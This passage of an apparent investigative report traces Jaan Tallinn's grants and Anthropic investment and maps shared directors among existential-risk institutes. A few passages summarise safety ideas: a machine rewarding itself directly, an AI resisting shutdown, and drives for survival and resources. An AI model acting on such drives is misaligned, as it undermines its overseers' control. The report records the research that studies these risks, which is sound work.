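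The funders, including Tallinn, draw similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much each funder wants to rely on one recommender's judgement before giving some of the budget to another. A computer then simulates the recommenders spending their shares according to their own curves. The panel debates the result and changes the curves. The process then produces a list of recommended grants, and the funders make the final decision.

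A simplified example shows why this differs from taking an average. Write m(x) for the value that a recommender places on the next dollar to a project that already has x dollars. Two recommenders have $200,000 each and take turns to spend $100,000 on whichever project has the highest m(x) for them, counting what the other has already given. They value each successive $100,000 as follows:

| Project | First recommender | Second recommender | Average |
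|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 6, 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 7, 4, 1 |
| B | 5, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 4, 2.5, 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 6, 4 | 4, 3, 2 |

The first recommender gives $100,000 to A, valuing that grant at 10, and the second gives $100,000 to C, valuing it at 8. On the next turn, the first recommender gives A another $100,000, because they value that at 6 and a grant to B at only 5. The second recommender gives C another $100,000. A and C end with $200,000 each, and B gets nothing.

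If the panel had averaged its scores, A would have received $200,000 and B and C $100,000 each. B loses under the simulation because it was neither recommender's favorite, though both quite liked it. C does well even though one of them considered it worthless. The fund intends this result. It prefers projects that excite at least one recommender to projects that everyone finds acceptable, on the theory that unusual ideas rarely win over a whole committee.

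This is a reasonable way to protect odd projects, and the Singularity Institute would probably have needed that protection in 2009. But one recommender's mistake can get a bad project funded despite well-founded objections. Discussion reduces that risk, though it also gives confident speakers a chance to change other people's curves.

The method also leaves the funders with considerable power. If the funder in the example trusted only the first recommender and gave that person all $400,000, A and B would receive $200,000 each and C nothing, even though nobody's opinion of the projects had changed. Tallinn no longer has to know an applicant, but he still helps decide how much weight each recommender's judgement gets.

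The recommenders can come from familiar circles. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten announced, in posts collected under the title *Jaan Tallinn*, that he would help evaluate the fund's grants, and elsewhere he credits Tallinn as a source of encouragement, advice or inspiration. He wrote that recent rounds had concentrated on making AI go well, through technical safety work, policy, and projects to preserve freedom and fairness as AI spreads. In 2011 it helped to meet Tallinn in person, for example in a shared taxi. Outsiders can now apply through a form, though the people who review it may still know many of the other applicants.

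### DeepMind and Anthropic

Tallinn also invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups by 2023, according to Semafor, including the two AI companies most relevant to this report. One was DeepMind, the London company whose founders included Shane Legg. Tallinn was an early backer and board member until Google bought it in 2014.

In 2021, Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. Accounts differ on who approached whom. Semafor reports that Tallinn heard Amodei was leaving OpenAI and contacted him immediately. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language retelling of a Forbes article, reports that Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. The two men had been introduced through MIRI and had known each other for years, so both accounts could be true.

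The investment is in some tension with what he had told an audience three years earlier, in 2018. He said then that he gave almost entirely to nonprofits, because an organization that pursues both profit and the good of the world must trade one against the other. He was particularly doubtful about AI companies that promised to do fundamental research and then turn it into a commercial advantage, which is roughly what Anthropic was going to do. He was talking about donations, and one can invest by different rules, but the trade-off he described also applies to investments.

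Tallinn had doubts at the time. He told Semafor that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation", since one more competitor could make everyone move faster. Instead of joining the board himself, he argued for Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who by then worked at Open Philanthropy, and Muehlhauser took a seat. Open Philanthropy was the largest donor to both MIRI and FHI, and Tallinn had funded MIRI, FHI and the AI company.

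### Profiting from a technology he fears

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. The shares closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at $1.27 trillion, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026).

The size of Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is less certain than headlines suggest. In September the Estonian business daily Äripäev estimated his fortune at €10.3 billion, counting his Anthropic shares for the first time, according to *В портфеле лидера ТОПа самых богатых есть инвестиции* (2026) in its Russian-language sister paper, Деловые ведомости. *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026), also in Деловые ведомости, reports that the estimate had reached €15.5 billion by the day of the share sale. Both figures cover everything he owns, so his stake was worth at most €15.5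 billion at the offer price, which is less than 2% of the company.

His financial interest is still enormous. If half of his assets were in Anthropic, the first day's rise added about €1.3 billion to his wealth, more than 20 times what his donations funded in all of 2024. The Wall Street Journal had already pointed out the contradiction in September, and Деловые ведомости, in *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026), summed up the Journal's article as the story of a man earning billions from a technology he fears.

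In 2023, Tallinn told Semafor, "I want to displace money that doesn't care." An AI company will raise money from somebody, and an investor who worries about safety can take the place of one who doesn't.

Tallinn's argument holds only when more people want to invest than the company has room for, because each of his dollars then keeps out another investor's. Otherwise, his money adds to what the company can spend. In early 2021, Anthropic was a new company looking for investors, and a lead investor like Tallinn usually reassures the others. His argument is therefore weakest for Anthropic, the investment that made him the most money. It would be stronger if his money had bought influence over the company's choices, and Muehlhauser's seat was an attempt to gain that influence.

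Tallinn told Semafor that the attempt, which he called "Plan A", had failed. He complained that people in the companies worried in private but avoided any public step to address the problem. He still considered Anthropic far more careful than its rivals, but he was no longer sure that it, or anyone, should be building such systems. He wanted governments to cap the computing power that companies may use to train new models. Later events also weaken the displacement argument, because the 2026 share sale raised $81.3 billion and Tallinn could not have displaced much of that.

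In December 2026 he went further, telling the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if humans lost control of AI (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He said AI was helping to build more AI and "that process needs to stop". He proposed a moratorium on training that would let people keep using existing models. He said governments had become more aware of the danger but were "still like nowhere" (The News International, 2026, *Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity*).

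Some critics see calls for regulation from inside the industry as a way for the largest developers to protect their lead, and others see predictions of doom as advertising. Tallinn's moratorium could protect Anthropic's lead, since the company could go on selling Claude without paying to train a successor while no new competitor could catch up. But a halt would more likely lower the price of his shares, because investors who valued the company at more than a trillion dollars were paying for growth that depends largely on better models.

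His record also suggests sincerity more than salesmanship. He was asking for limits on training in 2023, when Anthropic was a much smaller private company. In the BBC interview, he praised the Trump administration for stopping the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, which would be odd if he were thinking mainly of his investment.

Tallinn's giving still creates a conflict of interest. A researcher who wants to publish something damaging about Anthropic may depend on grants from him, and his wealth rises and falls with the company's value. Nothing suggests that he has ever punished a critic, and he criticizes the industry more harshly than many of the people he funds do. Grantees may be cautious anyway. His stated explanation covers why he invested in 2021, but not how he would treat grantees whose work threatens the shares he still holds.

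## How tightly connected was the network?

Tallinn gave money to the Singularity Institute and helped found CSER, so he linked the two organizations. To combine many ties like this, network analysts start with a two-mode network, which has people on one side and organizations on the other. They draw a line between a person and each organization that person had a tie to, but never directly between two people or two organizations.

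To turn this into a map of organizations alone, they join any two organizations that share at least one person. The calculation starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each organization, where 1 marks a tie and 0 marks none. The number of people that organizations i and j share is

n(i, j) = b₁ᵢb₁ⱼ + b₂ᵢb₂ⱼ + … 

Here b₁ᵢ is the first person's entry for organization i, b₂ᵢ is the second person's, and so on. Each person's product is 1 only if they had a tie to both organizations. If the sum is at least 1, the two organizations are joined.

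Density is the share of possible pairs that are joined. With k organizations and m joined pairs, it is

D = 2m / k(k − 1)

A density of 0 means no two organizations share anybody, and 1 means every pair does. One person with ties to r organizations joins r(r − 1)/2 pairs, so a person with three ties joins three pairs and a person with five joins ten. Density therefore depends heavily on the best-connected person.

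### Five organizations, ten pairs

There are ten possible pairs among the WTA, IEET, the Singularity Institute, FHI and CSER. The working ties of four people directly connect five of these pairs, a density of 0.5. Bostrom had ties to the WTA, IEET and FHI, Hughes to the WTA and IEET, Ó hÉigeartaigh to FHI and CSER, and Tallinn to the Singularity Institute and CSER. Without Bostrom, only three pairs are directly connected, and the network splits into two clusters, one with the WTA and IEET and the other with the Singularity Institute, FHI and CSER.

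That split disappears when one more person is included. Hughes (2002) announced the association's new board in *WTA Officers and Membership* on 20 January of that year. Bostrom was chair, Hughes was secretary, and Yudkowsky and Sandberg were among the members without a particular office. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute 18 months earlier, so he was a true interlock between the two organizations.

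| Person | WTA | IEET | Singularity Institute | FHI | CSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hughes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tallinn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Counting Yudkowsky's seat, which rests on a single line in an old email, raises the network's density to 0.6. With the seat included, removing Bostrom no longer splits the network in two. Four linked pairs of organizations remain, forming a chain from IEET through the WTA, the Singularity Institute and CSER to FHI.

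The WTA and the Singularity Institute later shared a second person, Ben Goertzel. UMBC ebiquity's biography, *Ben Goertzel*, lists him as the institute's research director and a WTA board member at the same time. It describes a March 2009 conference as upcoming, so it was written no later than that month. Adding Goertzel doesn't change the network's density, because Yudkowsky already linked the two organizations, but it makes the result less dependent on one email.

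Sandberg is harder to classify. The 2002 board seat gave him an office in the WTA, and IAmTranshuman's *Anders Sandberg* also calls him a co-founder. Counting him links the WTA to FHI, but Bostrom already links them, so the density stays at 0.6. If Bostrom is then removed, the network loses only one of its six linked pairs, IEET and FHI.

But Sandberg may never have held both posts at once. By his own account, he started at FHI in January 2006, four years after the board announcement. The University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty's *Anders Sandberg* puts him at another Oxford centre until 2007, working on a project about human enhancement. Unless he was still on the WTA's board when he joined FHI, he brought experience from one organization to the other but was not an interlock.

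Tallinn's gifts to FHI are large enough to count as a working tie. They connect FHI to the Singularity Institute and raise the network's density to 0.7. Adding Bostrom's advisory seats at the Singularity Institute and CSER raises it to 1, because he then has ties to all five organizations and alone connects all ten pairs.

| Ties counted, each row adding to the last | Pairs joined | Density | Pairs left without Bostrom |
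|---|---|---|---|
| Working ties of Bostrom, Hughes, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Tallinn | 5 | 0.5 | 3, in two clusters |
| Yudkowsky's WTA seat | 6 | 0.6 | 4, in one chain |
| Sandberg's WTA seat and FHI post | 6 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Tallinn's gifts to FHI | 7 | 0.7 | 6 |
| Bostrom's advisory seats | 10 | 1.0 | 6 |

The last step is the least trustworthy because it depends on two advisory seats held by Bostrom, and nobody has described the duties of either. Those seats take the network of five organizations from fairly well connected to completely connected. His seat at CSER is also the only link between CSER and either of the transhumanist organizations.

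The density also depends on which organizations are included. Adding the Foresight Institute to the five-person table would raise the number of possible pairs to 15. Its only clear working tie to the others is Eric Drexler, who co-founded it and later worked at FHI, so seven pairs would be connected and the density would fall from 0.6 to 0.47.

### One year at a time

All of these figures combine ties from more than two decades. Yudkowsky joined the WTA's board ten years before CSER existed, yet the combined map shows his seat and Tallinn's role at CSER as parts of one network. Counting only the posts people appear to have held in a given year gives a rather different history.

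In 2006 there were four organizations and six possible pairs. Bostrom connected the WTA, IEET and FHI to one another, so three pairs were connected, a density of 0.5. Hughes also connected the WTA and IEET. *Leadership changes at the WTA* (November 2006) reports that he had resigned as the WTA's executive director, mainly to put more effort into IEET, but he remained secretary of the board. The Singularity Institute was not connected to the other three. If Yudkowsky was still on the WTA's board, the density would be 0.67, but the 2002 announcement doesn't show whether he was still there in 2006.

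The density had certainly reached 0.67 by 2009. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009), Goertzel won a seat on the board that January for 2009 and 2010, while he was still the Singularity Institute's research director. The eight directors listed there do not include Bostrom or Hughes, but both were evidently still serving, because IEET (2010) reported a year later that they were stepping down, along with George Dvorsky and Mike Treder. Bostrom therefore stayed on the board for more than five years after 2004, the date of the last work for the association on his CV. He was a director of both the WTA and FHI for over four years.

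By the end of 2013, CSER had opened, which raised the number of possible pairs to ten, and Bostrom and Hughes had left Humanity+ (formerly the WTA). Ó hÉigeartaigh linked FHI to CSER, and Tallinn linked CSER to MIRI if his earlier gifts still count as a tie. Counting both links gives a density of 0.2, or 0.3 if Bostrom still held a post at IEET. An undated biography on the Brain Preservation Foundation's website lists Goertzel as an adviser to MIRI and vice chairman of Humanity+. If his advisory role dates from 2013, the link between those two organizations would add another 0.1.

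Even Ó hÉigeartaigh's tie to CSER was informal that year. The Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment describes his work for CSER as "consultant management". Counting him is reasonable because CSER's seed money was paying for that work, but requiring a formal post at both institutes would leave only Tallinn's pair.

| Period | Organizations | Pairs joined by working ties | Density |
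|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 2009 | 4 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| End of 2013 | 5 | 2 of 10 | 0.20 |
| All years pooled | 5 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |

These yearly figures are minimums, since a newly found list of directors could add a tie but is unlikely to remove one. Still, density fell sharply after 2009 because the transhumanist organizations had supplied most of the shared directors, and IEET's leaders left the Humanity+ board together in January 2010. CSER's arrival created new connections, but these were between the organizations that studied extinction. The pooled density of 0.6 is close to the figures for 2006 and 2009 but matches no year exactly.

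A map of connected pairs also counts each pair once, no matter how many people connected it. Four IEET people sat on the Humanity+ board until they all left on the same occasion, while the working ties between FHI and CSER in 2013 consisted of Ó hÉigeartaigh and little else.

### Was this unusual?

Overlap is common wherever a few institutions attract the same people and money, so a density of 0.6 may be less unusual than it sounds. The best large-scale evidence comes from American philanthropy. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) used tax forms from 685,397 nonprofits to trace nearly a million grants made between 2010 and 2019 to universities and other institutions involved in research. It reported that two funders who shared one recipient were 135 times more likely to share another than two funders picked at random.

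The figure of 135 is less dramatic than it sounds. The published version, *Mapping philanthropic support of science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2024), explains that funders who share one recipient have a 4.5% chance of sharing another. The figure comes from comparing that chance with the density of the whole network, which is the share of all possible funder–recipient links that exist, about 0.03%.

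That is a very easy test to pass, because some foundations give to hundreds of institutions and some universities receive grants from hundreds of foundations, so funders will often share recipients even if nobody coordinates. The published version therefore adds a stricter test, which shuffles the grants at random while keeping each funder's and each recipient's number of links. Funders still overlapped more than chance would produce, but pairs with two recipients in common were only 2.4 times as frequent in the real network as in the shuffled one.

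Geography explains part of the overlap. Two donors in the same state were 3.9 times as likely to share a recipient as two donors in different states. Harvard and MIT, which are neighbours, shared 113 foundation donors in 2019, or 40% of MIT's total. The early existential-risk organizations were scattered across two continents, but the Extropians list may have partly made up for the distance.

It would be a mistake to set 135 beside 0.6 and conclude that the existential-risk network was either loose or tight. The two numbers measure different things, as a small calculation shows. Shekhtman and colleagues used a clustering coefficient:

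C = 4 × (loops of four links) / (paths of three links)

A three-link path runs from one funder to a recipient, then to a second funder, then to a second recipient. If the first funder also supports the second recipient, the path closes into a loop. Each loop contains four such paths, so the formula multiplies the number of loops by four.

The table of five people and five organizations contains 18 of these paths and one loop, because Bostrom and Hughes were both at the WTA and IEET. So C is 4/18, or 0.22, about five times the figure for American funders. But the table also has 11 of its 25 possible ties, a density of 0.44. Dividing C by the density gives 0.5, compared with 135 for the funders. Since C can't exceed 1, the ratio for this table can't exceed 2.3. A ratio of 135 is possible only in a very large network where almost all the possible ties are missing.

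The samples differ just as much. Shekhtman and colleagues counted every American nonprofit funder whose electronic tax forms they could use. The five organizations here were chosen because people already knew they overlapped, and the table includes only people with at least two ties. The philanthropy data also leave out gifts from individuals and grants to foreign institutions, so they would not include Tallinn's own gifts or any grant to Oxford or Cambridge. The data are useful mainly as a reason not to treat shared connections as suspicious in themselves.

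British research is another reason not to infer a shared ideology from close ties, since none is needed to explain why universities like Oxford and Imperial College apply for grants together. *Funding shapes the anatomy of scientific research* (Ma, Mondragón and Latora, 2015) examined more than 43,000 projects that Britain's engineering and physical sciences council funded between 1985 and 2013. The leading universities worked with one another more than chance would predict and formed what the study calls a rich core, which included Oxford throughout. Over the years the core shrank from over a quarter of the institutions to between 4% and 8%, while the links within it grew denser.

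A fairer comparison would count, in the same way, the founders and directors shared among five small organizations from another young field, such as early nanotechnology or animal welfare research. Without that count, I can only guess that the result would be unremarkable.

### Mapping a field by careers

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) uses a similar map to trace the careers of about 60 leading figures in AI through around 40 organizations. Lines between people and organizations show jobs, research collaborations and investments, and the best-connected ones appear largest. OpenAI is at the centre. Many of its early researchers came from Google Brain, Google's former research group.

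Career moves show which way people went between organizations, which a list of shared directors does not. When Ilya Sutskever moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, he could take what he had learned with him, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh took his experience of managing FHI to Cambridge. Some people also go back, as three of the researchers who left OpenAI to help start Thinking Machines Lab did together in January 2026.

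Fletcher and Khan call the network "small and dense", but they give no density with that description, and they selected people because they held key leadership roles. They write that Elon Musk founded the Future of Life Institute, but its founders included Tegmark and Tallinn. A mistake like that would add a false working tie, and in a map of five organizations one false tie can change the density by 0.1 or more.

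Their larger claim is that the leading companies' habits converge when the same few people move among them. They label this a hypothesis, but later treat their map as confirming that the field is insular and conclude that its safety assumptions come from "a single culturally homogenous group". A record of who worked where can't establish that those people think alike. Their own account of Anthropic is evidence against this, since its founders had worked together at OpenAI and left because they disagreed with its approach to safety, a disagreement the map shows only as connections between the two companies.

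The early organizations had similar disagreements. Hughes published the WTA's board list in 2002 partly because people kept confusing his views with the association's, and he wanted to show that no single political viewpoint dominated it. IEET (2008) welcomed Goertzel as a fellow while he was at the Singularity Institute, where he and Yudkowsky disagreed about when to build AI. A board seat also doesn't prove influence. Yudkowsky's place on the WTA's board gave him a say in its decisions, but we can't tell from the list of directors whether he changed any of them, or even took part.

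Intent is even harder to infer from a map of the network. When the four directors left Humanity+ in 2010, a commenter under IEET's announcement welcomed the "divorce" and complained that Wikipedia still described IEET as "a stealthy organization" meant to make the WTA's leaders look respectable. The organizations did share directors, but a map would show the same overlap whether IEET was a front or, as Hughes's resignation in 2006 suggests, simply the project he preferred to work on.

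## Did shared people and money shape what the organizations worked on?

Two organizations may study the same subject because someone brought it from one to the other, because people who already agreed chose to work together, or because a donor to both wanted it studied. Dates can sometimes show which explanation is right, though a list of directors can't. If contact changed minds, people should have disagreed before they met and moved closer afterwards. If like-minded people sought each other out, they should have held the same views before working together. If donors chose the subject, the money should have come before the work, and the work should have changed when the funding changed.

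The best evidence would be statements the same people made before and after they met, and letters in which donors explained what their gifts were for. Many early statements by Bostrom and Yudkowsky survive. Private donors' instructions are much harder to find, so the case for or against donors' influence rests mainly on timing.

### The 2002 paper on existential risks

Bostrom presented an early version of his paper on existential risks at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. He announced a written version to the Extropians list on 12 May in a message titled *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2001). In it, he told anyone going to the TransVision conference in Berlin that he would present the paper again there. He wondered whether it might become a white paper for the Foresight Institute in a post on the institute's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*.

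The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which belonged to the WTA, published *Existential risks* (Bostrom, 2002) in March 2002, while Bostrom was at Yale. Oxford's catalogue gives IEET as the publisher, but IEET didn't exist until 2004, so it presumably took over the journal later. The catalogue also describes the paper as peer reviewed, but its first audiences were Foresight's members, the Extropians and the WTA.

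Several people in the network commented on *Existential Risks* before it was published. In the published version, Bostrom thanks Singularity Institute co-founder Brian Atkins, Robin Hanson, and Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, among others.

Ideas also moved in the other direction. Bostrom's list of ways humanity might suddenly die out includes a badly programmed superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. He refers readers to version 0.9 of Yudkowsky's text on Friendly AI for further analysis. According to Timelines, that version came out on 18 April 2001 and version 1.0 replaced it on 15 June, so Bostrom probably read it within two months of its release, before the Singularity Institute was a year old. He may also have picked up some of its vocabulary, since he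 describes the programmers' mistake as turning a "subgoal" into a "supergoal", a central term in Yudkowsky's text.

But Bostrom did not get his basic worry about superintelligence from the Singularity Institute. He began his essay *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) before the institute existed. In it, he put the chance of superintelligence within 40 years at more than 50%. He asked whether people could program such a mind to be good, whether it could outwit humans who had taken strict precautions, and whether one superintelligence could be used to control another.

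The essay also makes an argument about motivation. Suppose engineers reward a machine for solving physics problems, and the machine understands its own design and can change it. If its ultimate goal is the reward, it has no reason to solve the problems, because it can switch on the reward directly. Bostrom concluded that such a machine would need goals about the outside world. He revised the essay until September 1998, so some passages may date from after 1997. Yudkowsky was still confident in those years that superintelligent beings would be ethical, so he is an unlikely source for Bostrom's doubts.

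In 2001, Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wanted superintelligence to be developed early, a view that looks odd now. Bostrom recommended this in his paper because superintelligence could help people survive other dangers, above all nanotechnology. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first in his rough ranking of sudden threats to human survival, ahead of nuclear war, the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in, and badly programmed superintelligence. Yudkowsky was in a hurry for much the same reason. They could have come to this view without persuading each other, since fear of nanotechnology was common at the Foresight gatherings where such people met.

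### The book and conference of 2008

The next route was *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who had also commented on the 2002 paper. The book came out on 3 July 2008 with contributions from 26 experts, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's page advertising it (FHI, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008). FHI launched the book two weeks later at a conference in Oxford.

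The contents page lists 21 chapters after the editors' introduction. People from the Singularity Institute, IEET and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wrote four of them, and people associated with FHI wrote three more.

| Author | Organization | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute | Biases in judging global risks; artificial intelligence (two chapters) |
| James Hughes | IEET | Millennial thinking about apocalyptic threats |
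| Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder | Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | Nanotechnology |
| Robin Hanson | FHI research associate | Social collapse and extinction |
| Milan Ćirković | FHI associate | How the fact that we exist distorts estimates of risk |
| Peter Taylor | FHI research associate | Insurance |

A third of the chapters is a large share for such a small circle, but the subjects they covered matter more. The editors used outside specialists for asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, but for AI and nanotechnology they used people who had founded organizations to warn about those technologies. They may have had little choice, because few academics had written about either as a global catastrophe when Yudkowsky drafted his chapters in 2005. Still, an Oxford University Press book now included a self-taught writer's account of AI alongside chapters by a Nobel laureate in physics and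 a federal judge.

Martin Rees wrote the foreword four years before he helped found CSER. In it, he observes that Earth should remain habitable for another billion years and that even on that scale the 21st century may be a defining moment (Rees 2008, *Foreword*). Readers of Bostrom would have found this familiar. Rees had already published a book on the century's dangers in 2003, though, so the foreword shows that he and Bostrom agreed by 2008, not that either had convinced the other.

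Yudkowsky, Hughes, Phoenix and Treder also gave four of the conference's 21 talks. Yudkowsky spoke twice, once on thinking rationally about the end of the world and once on AI. The conference schedule lists no other talk on AI, and the book has only one chapter on it. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the institute's website on the subject, described catastrophic risk as one of four linked research programmes. So as late as July 2008, AI was a small part of one FHI research programme, although Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence for a decade.

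Hughes spoke about how to avoid "millennialist cognitive biases", the distortions that come from expecting an imminent apocalypse or paradise. Bostrom had evidently invited some people who would not confirm the importance of the Singularity.

### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

In November 2006 FHI and Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog about correcting errors in one's own thinking. A notice from that month, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), names Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among those who launched it and describes it as part of FHI. The blog had a few dozen authors, according to its *About* page, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts.

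Yudkowsky, one of the Singularity Institute's founders, was a main writer for more than two years on a blog that carried Oxford's name. In February 2009 he started a separate site, LessWrong, with his old posts as its first material. FHI was one of its sponsors, but it is unclear whether FHI did much for it. *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, a comparison of the two institutes, notes that both claimed credit for LessWrong, but gives it all to the Singularity Institute because the site was largely Yudkowsky's creation.

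The Singularity Institute benefited from LessWrong, which it called a key place for recruitment. It reported that many people in its visiting fellows programme had first discovered the institute there. Overcoming Bias had an even larger effect through one reader, Jaan Tallinn, who found Yudkowsky's writing on it, then gave money to the Singularity Institute, and later helped to found and pay for CSER. This is the clearest case in which one organization's project changed what happened at two others, and it involved no shared director or adviser.

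Sharing a blog did not make Hanson and Yudkowsky agree, however. In November and December 2008, they debated at length how suddenly AI might outgrow human control. Yudkowsky thought a single project could race ahead of everyone else, while Hanson expected slower progress spread across many groups. They had known each other for about ten years, which suggests that contact did not reliably change minds in this network.

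### FHI turns to AI

FHI spent its first few years mainly on human enhancement. According to Sandberg, its researchers had long talked about the danger of AI, but it was not a core part of their academic work. By 2010 they had finished most of their research on cognitive enhancement and thought the subject would matter less in the coming years than AI or global catastrophe.

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk. The chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, because he found the problem of controlling a superintelligence much deeper than he had expected. He and his colleagues discussed the drafts in a study group, which also produced separate papers.

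The LessWrong list *Link dump Future of Humanity Institute technical reports* includes a 2010 report by the mathematician Stuart Armstrong called "Utility Indifference". It proposed designing an AI's goals so that it would be indifferent to whether some event happened, such as people switching it off, and would have no reason to prevent it. Sandberg writes that FHI hired Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011. If that date is right, Armstrong was working on the problem for the institute before he had that job.

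FHI held its first conference specifically about AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, in January 2011. Demis Hassabis spoke there for the new company DeepMind, and participants received an early manuscript of what became *Superintelligence*. The institute hired a second safety researcher, Daniel Dewey, in 2012. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and made FHI famous.

The Singularity Institute contributed people and research to this work. Around 2010 it made a list of academic papers it wanted written. One of its researchers, Carl Shulman, wrote with Bostrom about what evolution suggests about how hard it is to build AI, and with Sandberg about AI and brain emulation. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote their chapter on the ethics of AI in the same period. A topic on the list, how to contain a superintelligence, apparently led to a chapter by Dewey. If that is right, FHI hired someone who had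 already worked on the Singularity Institute's questions.

The central ideas of *Superintelligence* are easier to trace than to credit to anyone in particular. Bostrom (2012) set out two of them in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a machine won't become kind just by becoming intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that minds with very different final goals would want some of the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival.

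Bostrom didn't get the orthogonality thesis from the Singularity Institute, since he had defended its core against Yudkowsky in 1998. Yudkowsky later changed his mind. But the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already made an argument similar to the instrumental convergence thesis in a 2008 conference paper. Sandberg describes both theses as examples of how FHI "formalized many discussions" already under way among people worried about AI safety.

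In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Brundage (2015) found the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier writing on the subject, which he described as mostly conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books. One of the volumes he cites, *Singularity Hypotheses*, contained chapters by the Singularity Institute's researchers, who had helped to sustain interest in the subject before Bostrom's book.

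Progress in AI may also explain the timing. Ough (2025) points out in *The Misfit Prodigy* that AI research was emerging from a long slump in the early 2010s and that FHI's staff paid more attention to it as machine learning advanced. On this view, FHI would have turned to AI even if the Singularity Institute had never existed. But this explanation fits the dates only partly, because Bostrom's AI chapter was already growing too long in 2009, before the most striking advances. Thousands of computer scientists also watched the same progress without deciding that it threatened human survival, so FHI's earlier beliefs must have mattered.

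The evidence best fits the view that like-minded people found one another and then worked out the details together. Bostrom was worried about superintelligence before the Singularity Institute existed, and several people at FHI shared his interest. Contact with Yudkowsky, Shulman and others gave them arguments, co-authors and probably a recruit. It may also have led them to turn to the subject sooner, but testing that would require Bostrom's drafts and letters from 2009, or a comparison with a similar philosopher who never met these people.

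### What the donors changed

Most of the large gifts specifically for AI came after FHI had turned to the subject. By the end of 2012, the institute had held its first AI conference, hired its first safety researchers and published its main theoretical paper. Grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) followed in 2015, and grants from Open Philanthropy in 2017 and 2018. Ough calls Elon Musk's donation the first major funding for technical work on AI safety, and Musk gave it after *Superintelligence* came out.

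The Martin School, which supplied most of FHI's income in this period, is a possible exception. The school gave FHI a second round of funding in 2011, which may have helped pay for the new AI work, but Bostrom's book was well under way by then.

In other cases, donors did change what FHI studied. The European Union paid it to study human enhancement, and Sandberg writes that the institute tried to produce what the grant required while protecting time for the questions it cared about. FHI later did research with Amlin, which Sandberg thought was useful but "not a natural fit", and the work eventually moved to another Oxford institute.

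Neither of these funders belonged to the network. Sandberg quotes a LessWrong commenter who defended FHI and blamed its scattered output on a shortage of unrestricted private gifts. The commenter said researchers had to apply for academic grants and then do work "less relevant to the important problems we would rather be working on". The comment was partly an appeal for money, so its writer had a reason to exaggerate, but it is plausible because Sandberg says much the same about those years. Sandberg adds that FHI had to hire people whose work made sense to the outside faculty members on appointment panels.

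In a 2010 fundraising campaign, the Singularity Institute let donors pay for particular research papers from its list. They funded only two, and most of the money went into general funds. Those donors evidently trusted the staff to choose the subjects, though they had already narrowed the choice considerably by giving to an institute that worked on little besides AI.

Private donors probably had most of their influence by finding groups that were already studying what interested them and helping those groups grow, so they seldom needed to tell anyone what to study. After Open Philanthropy's grants, FHI expanded its work on AI governance, biological threats and the ethics of future populations. In a footnote to his 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that a million dollars could make a vast difference to research on existential risks, while the same sum spent on world peace would be a drop in the ocean.

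Sandberg, who worked at FHI, describes one case in which a shared member influenced its choice of topics. Toby Ord, one of FHI's first researchers, helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. The movement took up FHI's interest in existential risk, and FHI in turn began to choose topics by asking where its work would make the most difference compared with what others would do anyway.

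### IEET and CSER went their own ways

IEET and FHI shared a founder, and both began with a strong interest in human enhancement. IEET's website also carries Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). But IEET did not turn to AI as FHI did. Hughes, who ran IEET, had argued in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* that democratic governments should regulate enhancement technologies for safety and make them available to everyone. IEET called its outlook "technoprogressive" and wrote about rights, health and equality at least as much as about extinction.

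Sharing a founder was not enough to give two organizations the same agenda. IEET's work matched the interests of Hughes, who was there every day, much more closely than those of Bostrom, who was busy in Oxford.

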